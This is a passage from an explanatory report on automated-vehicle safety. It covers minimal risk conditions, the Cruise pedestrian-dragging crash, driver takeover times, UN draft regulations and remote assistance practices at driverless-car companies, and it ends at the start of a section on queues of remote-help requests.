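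The drafters have not settled these questions. In April 2026 they proposed deleting an explanation of how the fallback differs between features with and without a fallback user because the working group had not fully explored the matter, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In September the UK circulated a paper that still listed as open how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what duties follow it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance is still a draft, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

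### Does a stop in a live lane count?

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues for a minimum standard in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. He separates two ideas that the term MRC combines. The attainable MRC is the best state that a particular ADS can reach, given the limits of the system, the vehicle and the road. The expected MRC is the state that a fully working ADS should reach in the same vehicle on the same road. Smith's minimum standard would require the expected MRC to be outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle makes that impossible.

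He gives three examples. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected MRC. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that the car needs to check its path to the shoulder, a stop in the lane is only the attainable MRC, not the expected one. The ADS has failed in this case, because the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder.

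Smith's strongest argument is that defining a minimal risk condition (MRC) as whatever state a system can reach would eliminate Level 3 as a category. Level 4 requires the automated driving system to reach an MRC without human help, so any system that reliably stops the car would qualify as Level 4. This definition would also favour poor design, because a car without enough backup power would face a lower standard after a power failure than a car with plenty.

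The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium makes the opposing case in *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019). It also prefers parking outside the lane, but it lists many situations in which stopping in the current path is the best or only option. These include a broken axle, a flooded road, a sudden white-out, large-scale contradictions between redundant sensors, and a main power failure in stop-and-go traffic where the reserve runs out before the car can reach the side. The consortium wants such stops to count as valid minimal risk conditions.

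The two positions agree on the broken axle and the flooded road. They differ on failures inside the ADS, such as the contradictory sensors, and similarly on the reserve battery, because a larger one might have lasted until a gap appeared. There is also little dispute over some of the consortium's most dramatic examples. When a swarm of insects blinds several sensors at once, or a cyberattack disables the ADS, the consortium classes the resulting stop as a failure mitigation strategy, not an MRC.

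Smith's argument is stronger, because his standard doesn't forbid the stop. A car that loses its sensors in a collision with a deer should still brake in its lane if that is its safest option, and Smith accepts that such failures are inevitable and sometimes tolerable. His standard changes only how engineers and regulators classify the event afterwards. If they count it as a failure, the manufacturer has a reason to add a second sensor or a bigger battery.

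Smith admits that the standard has a practical weakness because it depends on a distinction between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle that is hard to make. A brake actuator might belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed entirely around automation.

An anomalous input usually exposes a limitation of the automated driving system (ADS), not of the road or the vehicle. If mud on a lens forces the motorway car to stop in its lane, the ADS has not met the expected minimal risk condition (MRC), because the road and the vehicle would both have allowed a stop on the shoulder. Fog is less clear-cut, because stopping in the lane is acceptable if no driver could safely have reached the shoulder, but is a failure if only the camera was unable to cope.

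The consortium adds to Smith's argument by asking designers to ensure that the car can make a controlled stop at every moment, even while it is attempting a better manoeuvre. A car that can travel at 120 km/h, for example, must always keep enough power in reserve to brake from that speed, and it must then remain stationary without power. The consortium also calls for criteria for when a car should stop where it is instead of continuing its attempt to park.

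### The Cruise crash, second by second

Both sides of this dispute assume that the car perceives its surroundings roughly correctly. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, chose its manoeuvre after misreading its surroundings. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath.

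Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. The times below are Koopman's reconstruction from Exponent's report, measured from the taxi's impact with the pedestrian. The empty taxi was in the kerb lane beside the Nissan, and both had just set off from a red light.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The taxi is doing about 9 km/h and accelerating. |
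| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's. The taxi has reached about 22 km/h. |
| −4.8 | The taxi's own predictions for her path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in front of the Nissan. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without having braked. |
| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her. It recognises her only intermittently from here on. |
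| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Braking now would avoid her, but the taxi speeds up slightly. |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering at 31 km/h. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h. Its collision detection system registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her along the road at up to 12 km/h. |
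| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement. |
| 5.8 | The software detects the wheel slip, enters a degraded mode and begins a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet, or 6 metres. |

According to Cruise's published summary of Exponent's findings, the taxi on impact misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the taxi failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane, where moving would gain it almost nothing.

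Exponent found no hardware or software fault, but the taxi's design could not handle what had happened. The software that diagnosed the collision relied on object tracking from just before impact, and that tracking had already failed. The car's body also hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or follow them.

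The taxi's data still gave reason for doubt. As Koopman points out, it had braked for something in the road ahead that its software treated as a possible vulnerable road user. Moments earlier, a pedestrian it was tracking had disappeared a few feet away. Yet it began to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

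Wheel slip, a much simpler signal, limited the harm. It doesn't depend on recognising objects, so it remained informative after the taxi's interpretation of the scene had become wrong. Without it, the taxi might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. When a car's perception may be unreliable, the car should therefore choose its manoeuvre, as far as it can, using evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect part. The fallback plans that use only wheel speed and similar measurements follow the same principle.

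Koopman's analysis is limited by its sources, which were published, partly redacted reports that Cruise had commissioned. He advises readers to assume that the reports put the company in the best possible light, so the facts he criticises most heavily are ones that Cruise's own consultants recorded. After the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because officials said that Cruise had not told them about the dragging, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

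### Should a car move again after a collision?

The expected-harm method shows why the second movement was too risky. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a kerb lane for a few minutes. This ratio is invented but not extreme. Pulling over at once is then worthwhile only if the probability that someone is under the car is below about 0.1%. A system that has just hit an unidentified object and lost track of a pedestrian cannot be that confident that nobody is there.

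Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also thinks a short wait for remote assistance is justified. In this case, remote staff connected to the taxi within 5 seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis that blocked streets had encouraged Cruise to design its cars to move again quickly.

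An early 2026 draft of the global regulation had a stricter rule, requiring a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objected that this relies on such agents being nearby, while emergency response times vary widely across the country. The objection has some merit. Emergency responders reached the Cruise taxi in about 8 minutes, but that was in the middle of a large city. A car on a rural motorway could wait much longer in a fast lane, endangering its occupants and the traffic behind it.

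One compromise could be based on the EU's provision for moving a stopped vehicle. After a collision, the car would stay still until a person, on board or remote, had checked the scene and asked it to move. The ADS would then drive at no more than 6 km/h, half the top speed the Cruise taxi reached while dragging the pedestrian. This would not be enough if the person could not see beneath and beside the car. In San Francisco, the first video the taxi sent to remote staff lasted 3 seconds and showed only the collision, although the car's side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time.

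## Can a human driver take over in time?

In the stops described so far, the car deals with its doubtful camera alone. A Level 3 car can also ask its fallback user to drive. Engineers call this alert a takeover request, and UN rules call it a transition demand. A full takeover has six steps:

1. Warning: the car sounds a chime, shows a symbol or vibrates the seat, and keeps driving.
2. Eyes: the driver notices the alert and looks up at the road.
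3. Hands and feet: the driver puts down whatever they were holding and reaches for the wheel and pedals.
4. Understanding: the driver works out where the other vehicles are, what is wrong and whether to brake or steer.
5. Action: the driver brakes or steers for the first time.
6. Stable control: the driver holds the lane and a safe gap without overcorrecting.

Researchers usually stop timing at the fifth step. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as the interval between the request, or a critical event on the road, and the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. A driver can respond in these ways before understanding the scene. For example, someone startled by a chime may brake within two seconds and only then look in the mirror.

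Drivers can watch the road without understanding what is happening. The European Transport Safety Council's *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems* cites a 2018 Volvo study in which drivers supervising an automated system crashed while watching the road because their minds had drifted. The Scottish Law Commission, which reviewed the law on automated vehicles with its counterpart for England and Wales, accordingly says a transition demand (a request for the driver to take over) must give drivers a clear signal to more than one sense and time to become aware of the situation.

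### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The studies yielded 520 group averages for take-over time, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The team also compared groups within the same study that differed in one respect.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
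|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Having had eyes closed | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
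| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

The overall average probably makes drivers look faster than they would be on an ordinary trip. More than half of the 520 averages came from highly urgent scenarios, in which a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants were told to react as fast as possible. Drivers take longer when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Practice also makes drivers faster, and a driver who hasn't had a request for months is more like a participant on the first attempt than on the second.

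There is little evidence on drowsy drivers. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their analysis because studies often did not record it. For a sleeping driver, the extra 1.19 seconds is more likely to be a minimum than a typical figure, because closing one's eyes is not the same as sleeping and grogginess after sleep can last for minutes.

### The slowest drivers

A safe design has to work for slow drivers as well as average ones. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-urgent requests to take control, such as before a planned motorway exit. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a distracting task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres during the fastest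 takeover and about 800 during the slowest. The researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

Some of the slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between a driver's ability to take over and their motivation. In the experiment with the slowest average takeover time they report, the car gave a 60-second countdown.

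Still, some drivers will respond slowly even to urgent requests. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the meta-analysis used group averages, so individuals could have taken much longer, and that it did not examine the quality of the takeover. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average time was longer (a correlation of 0.82). Holding a phone is therefore likely to delay the slowest drivers by more than the average 1.33 seconds.

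Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that takeover times average 3.4 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.8 and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 125 would then need more than ten seconds. A study with 20 participants, a common size in this field, would have a 15% chance of including at least one such driver, and it would need about 370 participants to have a 95% chance.

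According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance on this problem in April 2026. Manufacturers would test with people whose skills and behaviour resemble those of the expected users, not only with engineers, and would be encouraged to justify the number of participants with calculations.

### Ten seconds and 278 metres

UN Regulation 157 gives an unresponsive driver at least ten seconds to take over, while the car keeps driving, before the car begins to stop by itself. It may begin stopping sooner after a severe failure.

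| Time | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | Average in Zhang and colleagues | 76 m |
| 7 s | Least time for a fully distracted driver, in a 2015 review | 194 m |
| 10 s | Regulation 157 | 278 m |
| 19.8 s | Slowest group average in Zhang and colleagues | 550 m |
| 25.7 s | Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton | 714 m |

Ten seconds is therefore ample for most drivers to reach the controls. A 2017 review cited by Zhang and colleagues also judged it adequate for a takeover, although the driver's state and the traffic affect the result. It is less certain whether ten seconds is enough for drivers to drive well afterwards, because the largest body of evidence covers only their first action.

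### Why a sudden anomaly is the worst case

A car can announce a motorway exit minutes ahead, but mud can cover a camera lens without warning. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and can then reliably see only 50 metres ahead, it covers that distance in 1.8 seconds. Drivers in the meta-analysis took 2.25 seconds on average to intervene even in highly urgent scenarios, so the car itself would have to brake hard.

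A car travelling at a constant 100 km/h covers 278 metres in the ten seconds it gives the driver to take over, and its perception must stay reliable for that whole distance. Braking at 2 m/s² shortens the distance to 178 metres, but leaves the car travelling at only 28 km/h on a motorway.

The driver also takes over at a difficult moment. They could not anticipate the request, there may be traffic on both sides, and the alarm does not identify its cause, so it gives no indication of what to look for. Airline pilots face a similar surprise when an autopilot disconnects.

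Handover works best when the problem affects only the machine. If mud covers the camera, the driver can still see clearly through the windscreen and, given time to look up, may well drive better than the car. Handover is less useful when low sun, fog or a laser is the problem, because these can blind both the driver and the camera.

For a UN meeting in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have proposed that a car relying on a fallback user should head for a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a safe handover, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The driver would then not have to take over in a situation the car could no longer handle.

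### When nobody can take over

The draft UN Regulation 185 distinguishes two types of automated driving feature. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user and an ADSF-2 feature does not, although SAE points out that the vehicle may still have people in it. The label applies to each feature rather than to the whole vehicle, so one car could have an ADSF-1 feature for motorways and an ADSF-2 feature for car parks.

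If the driver of a car using an ADSF-1 feature has fainted or is fast asleep, repeating the request to take over won't help. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the system must check that the user is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if the user is absent or does not respond.

An empty driver's seat is easier to detect. Under Regulation 157, the car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the seat belt, and it stops if nobody takes over. A car using an ADSF-2 feature can keep driving with the seat empty.

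A passenger without a licence is a harder case, because a camera can detect posture and gaze but not whether someone can drive. Such a passenger might press the button that switches off an ADSF-2 feature. The same four countries and ETSC point out that the current text could be misread as requiring the car to start a handover whenever a user asks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they would allow a handover only if the system can assess that the user is available to drive. But an alert 14-year-old in the driver's seat could pass a posture and gaze check without being able to drive. A manufacturer could add a safeguard by linking manual control to a licensed driver's key or phone.

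### Who counts as "suitably engaged"?

Regulation 185 calls a user "suitably engaged" when they are ready to receive control. The draft calls for checking whether the user is touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. In spring 2026, the drafters accepted guidance that divides this area into zones: the windscreen, side windows, three mirrors and instrument display. Looking at one zone may be enough in some situations but not in others.

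The October proposals would change the test in three ways. The user would have to be physically in a position to operate the controls, instead of just touching the wheel. This change makes sense, because a person can rest a hand on the wheel while reading. The user's gaze could cover several zones instead of one. They would also need to have responded appropriately to the transition. This last condition comes closest to testing whether someone can drive well, although it doesn't define an appropriate response.

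Other proposals from the same group concern the handover itself:

- The car would give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning if the user does not re-engage in time.
- It would reduce its own steering and braking gradually as the user takes over, and could increase them again if the vehicle's response became unsafe.
- If the user was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the car would end the handover, explain why and go to a mitigated risk condition.
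- When the handover began, it would suspend any entertainment that it provides only during automated driving.

The experiments support the first of these, since purely visual alerts produced much slower takeovers. The last would stop a film on the car's own screen but not one on the driver's phone, and handheld devices delayed takeovers by over four times as much as hands-free visual tasks.

The proposals are not yet law. The UN working group responsible for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

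### Handing back to assisted driving

In December 2025, Germany and the UK proposed letting an ADS fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The car would keep steering and controlling its speed, but the person would become responsible for supervising it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers such assistance systems, which correspond to Level 2.

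This could make the transfer smoother, because the driver would not have to hold the lane unaided while still working out what is happening. But it could also confuse the driver, because the car would feel much the same after the change even though the driver's duties would be very different. This risk may grow as assistance improves. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that permit previously restricted assistance features, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

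Assisted driving is also a poor response to an anomalous camera image if it relies on the same camera. It would be more useful when the ADS is working properly but is about to leave its operational design domain, for example at the end of an approved stretch of motorway. In 2026, the drafters still listed transitions from automated to assisted driving as future work.

### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

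The case for Level 3 rests partly on the weaknesses of Level 2. In a presentation on the UN's work on assisted driving, Bocharov (2021) identified two main risks: a poor system needs constant correction, and a very good one leads drivers to stop supervising it. ETSC's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* argues that people are not good at prolonged monitoring. At Level 3, drivers only have to respond to a clear signal, which most participants in the experiments did within a few seconds. A driver who takes over can also continue to the next exit, whereas the car alone might have stopped in its lane.

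The case for going straight to Level 4 draws on the same experiments. Some drivers take far longer than average to respond, a quick response may be a bad one, and a sudden anomaly may leave no time for any response. Another argument, based on design, is that unless a car can always reach an acceptable stop by itself, it depends on the driver for safety exactly when the driver is least prepared.

The choice between a handover and a stop depends on how often takeovers go wrong. When the alarm is real, stopping in the lane causes a harm of 10 and driving on as before causes 100, in the invented units used earlier. If a good takeover causes no harm and a bad one causes 100, handing over is better than stopping only if fewer than one takeover in ten goes badly. The meta-analysis did not measure takeover quality, so it cannot be used to estimate that rate.

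Level 3 is therefore easiest to justify for planned handovers, where the car can give plenty of notice and stop by itself if the driver does not respond. For a sudden anomaly, the car should start its own response at once and let the driver take over if ready. The motorway car would slow down as it sounded the alert, keep steering with the sensors it still trusts, and leave enough distance to stop if the driver does not respond.

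## What can remote staff do for a driverless vehicle?

A driverless taxi has no fallback user, so when its software can't interpret a situation with confidence, it can send a question to a person in an office. Much of the public information about this work comes from a US Senate inquiry. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey put 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

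### One request for help

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to wait for such a bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the request for help went as follows:

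1. The car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did.
2. It sent remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car accepted the answer and drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had first reacted correctly, and the human's answer made its behaviour worse.

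Most companies describe a similar procedure. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told the inquiry that its staff give only information or advice, which a lorry acts on only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo explained that each request goes to a free agent with the right certificate, who answers within seconds and returns to the pool rather than watching a particular car. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and usually finds a solution before the agent answers. Motional's cars propose a plan, which the agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area.

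If mud covers the motorway car's front camera, a remote agent sees the same smeared image the car receives and must rely on the other sensors, whereas a driver could look through the windscreen. An attacker who deceives the camera may also deceive the agent.

### Monitoring, assistance, driving and termination

The draft UN regulation on automated driving mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. In October 2026, the UK suggested sorting the terms into four categories, GlobalAutoRegs reports:

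- Remote termination disables automated driving features until someone lifts the order.
- Remote fleet management means observing vehicles without driving them. This category covers remote monitoring.
- Remote assistance leaves the ADS driving.
- Remote driving puts a person outside the vehicle in control.

The UK proposes agreeing on definitions first, without adding new requirements. Even the existing UN terms have caused confusion, and proposed UNECE guidance explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were intended to mean the same thing.

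The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote assistance to exclude the driving task, the fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention. Under that definition, a company can't rely on a remote agent to prevent a crash. The agent helps the trip continue, and the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without help.

### What the law allows

| Place | Remote role | Powers and limits |
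|---|---|---|
| Germany | Technical supervisor | Can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the system |
| EU | Remote intervention operator | Can help the vehicle but may not drive it |
| UK | Staff of a licensed operator | Separate treatment of assistance and remote driving |
| California | Remote operator | Must be able to immobilise the vehicle |
| China | Remote safety officer | At least one for every three driverless taxis |
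| US (federal) | None yet | Voluntary guidance in preparation |

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, gives the most detailed procedure. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first put itself in a minimal risk condition (MRC). It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the technical supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

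Under EU rules, a remote intervention operator can do an on-board operator's tasks from outside the vehicle when it is safe to do so. However, according to the definition quoted by the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2024), this person "shall not drive" and the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving.

According to the Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), no express rule in the UK requires a driver to be inside the vehicle. The Law Commission discusses separate licences for companies that drive vehicles remotely and for operators of automated vehicles with no user in charge.

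California's rules focus on emergencies. A 2024 law provides for a remote operator who can immobilise the vehicle (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Companies must also respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

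China's transport ministry set its staffing ratio in its December 2023 guidelines. The US federal government has no equivalent. In July 2026 it began updating its automated-vehicle guidance, for the first time since 2017 according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Remote assistance is one of the proposed topics, and NHTSA will take comments until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

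### What companies disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, combines the companies' replies with later correspondence. The delays below are one-way, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Where remote staff work | Network delay | Can they drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 | No |
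| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | US | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | As a last resort, at up to 16 km/h |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 from abroad | No, but see the recovery tool below |
| Zoox | US | At worst 333 ms | No |

No company disclosed how often its vehicles receive help, but Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars can get. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Agents work about 11,760 hours a week in total, while the cars make more than 400,000 paid trips. Even if the agents were never idle, they could give each trip an average of less than two minutes of attention. China's ratio of one person for every three cars would require 1,000 people for 3,000 cars on the road at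 once.

The companies also gave no figures for how often remote advice is wrong. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo measures agents' correctness and withdraws their certification after a mistake, but it treats details of the incidents as confidential. Even if only one trip in ten needed an answer and only one answer in 1,000 were wrong, Waymo's agents would make about 40 mistakes a week.

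The agents' location and qualifications attracted more attention. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent in the school bus case had a US licence, but that agent was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is unlikely to explain what happened. Shifts last 12 hours at Aurora and 7 hours and 45 minutes at May Mobility, where staff get a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

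After publishing the findings, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate and announced plans for legislation on location, delay, qualifications and reporting.

### How much delay can remote driving tolerate?

In remote driving, video travels from the car to the remote driver, the driver reacts, and a command travels back. Until the new command arrives, the car follows the previous one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers 4.2 metres at 50 km/h, but only half a metre at 6 km/h.

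The inquiry compares this figure with one-way delays, but a remote driver has to wait for signals to travel in both directions. Motional's link would take 380 milliseconds for the round trip. Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives median one-way delays, which would mean round trips of about 300 milliseconds for US centres and 500 for centres abroad if both directions are equally fast. The driver's reaction time adds to these delays. May Mobility's worst-case delay is also more than three times its usual one, so typical figures understate how long a driver may have to wait.

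Remote assistance can tolerate much longer delays than remote driving because the ADS still handles braking and steering. The inquiry found no research or federal standard that limits the delay for remote assistance. When the whole exchange takes several seconds, an extra 100 milliseconds to reach the Philippines makes little difference. The inquiry's concern about distance therefore applies more to remote driving, which Waymo says it does not use, than to remote assistance.

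### Moving a stopped car

The EU sets a limit of 6 km/h for moving a stopped vehicle to a better place. At that speed, an ADS that takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² can stop the car within about 1.3 metres.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. When all other options have failed, they can take over a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). With a network round trip of 0.4 seconds and a human reaction time of one second, a remote driver braking equally hard would need nearly 10 metres to stop from 10 mph. Tesla does check the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands, and it limits acceleration.

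Waymo has a recovery tool for cars that have stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed, a 20-metre move would take about 22 seconds, and the car would be partly in the traffic lane for much of that time. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, but it is hard to classify because the agent decides when the car moves. As of February 2026, agents had used the tool only in training.

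When a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This sequence was much better than the one in the Cruise crash, but Waymo's design may not guarantee it. Waymo told the Senate inquiry that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a human has confirmed it.

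### Who decides when the human and the vehicle disagree?

All seven companies told the inquiry that their vehicles would not carry out a move they assessed as unsafe, even if the human approved it. German law also requires the vehicle to check a manoeuvre specified by the supervisor and, if it would endanger people, go to an MRC instead.

The vehicle should make the final decision about whether its path is clear, because it has newer information than remote staff. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers 28 metres in the five seconds that an answer might take. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

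In the school bus case, the agent misinterpreted the scene, and checking for obstacles in the car's path would not necessarily have caught the mistake. But the vehicle shouldn't be able to overrule the agent every time they interpret a scene differently. If it stopped because it mistook an empty bag for a solid object, the agent has to be able to correct it.

It would be better to combine the agent's answer with the vehicle's own evidence. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the bus signals are active, and the agent gives the wrong answer one time in 100. After the agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is still 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, which is too high for driving past children. If a second agent with the same error rate independently gives the same answer, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But two agents looking at the same poor image may make the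 same mistake, so the second should ideally see a different camera view.

The opposite conflict arises when the vehicle judges a move safe and the human wants it to stay put. Waiting usually does little harm, so the human should normally prevail. But if the car is in a dangerous place, such as a railway crossing, ordering it to halt at once could be worse than letting it continue. It would be safer for the human to order the trip to end and let the vehicle choose the nearest acceptable place to stop.

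Waymo's cars sometimes ask remote staff for help even when they could confidently proceed, so a car may already be moving when they answer "No". It should then stop only if it can do so safely. The UK's October paper suggests possible future requirements for what an automated driving system must do when expected remote support does not arrive, but there should also be a rule for when remote staff and the system disagree.

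### Is a car that waits for an answer in a safe state?

A car that pauses for a few seconds at a junction affects traffic much as a hesitant driver does. If a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, a 10-second wait delays about three of them and a two-minute wait about 40. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars may request confirmation at traffic lights that have lost power, then wait until a remote agent responds. Agents usually respond promptly, but they took longer during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when many cars sent requests at once.

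A safe state is one the car could stay in if remote staff never answered. It could stay in a parking bay, for example, but not in the middle of a junction. A car waiting in a traffic lane has not reached a safe state, so it needs a plan for when the answer is late. If nobody responds to an Aurora lorry, it carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that plans like this assume the vehicle can get off the road without the help it has just requested.

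California's reporting rules cover only some of these waits. The California State Assembly explains that a stop in an active lane counts as a "vehicle immobilization" only if someone must retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, receives an answer and drives away would not count. The utilities regulator's measure includes any stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

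Setting a time limit for each type of place would keep a driverless car from waiting too long for remote staff to respond. On a motorway, the car should ask for help while it is still moving and start heading for the shoulder before the answer arrives. At a quiet junction, it could wait perhaps 20 seconds, then turn onto a side street or pull over if it is safe, and keep waiting there.

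## What happens when many driverless vehicles stop at once?

A time limit on waiting works for a single car because the car usually has somewhere else to go. If several hundred cars reach their limits within a few minutes, they compete for the same kerbs and side streets, and other traffic has fewer ways around them.

When several driverless cars respond with the same manoeuvre, stopping in their lanes, the harm can grow much faster than the number of cars. Suppose a road has three lanes that can each carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, and 3,000 vehicles arrive every hour. If one car stops, the other two lanes can carry 3,600 an hour, so traffic slows but keeps flowing. If a second car stops in another lane, only 1,800 an hour get through and the queue grows by 20 vehicles a minute. If a third car blocks the remaining lane, nothing gets through, including ambulances.

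Many driverless cars can stop at once because the cars in a fleet share software, a mobile network and remote staff, and a single event such as a power cut can affect them all. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent vehicles or components together. An attacker might also create such a cause deliberately. If 1,000 cars instead each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in a given hour, one would stop on average, and 100 stops in the same hour would be practically impossible.

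### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of their requests to remote staff for confirmation added to the congestion already on the streets.

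Fortune reported that some cars stopped short of the junction with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of it, forcing drivers to swerve around them. One resident saw five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his home. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

### How a queue of requests grows

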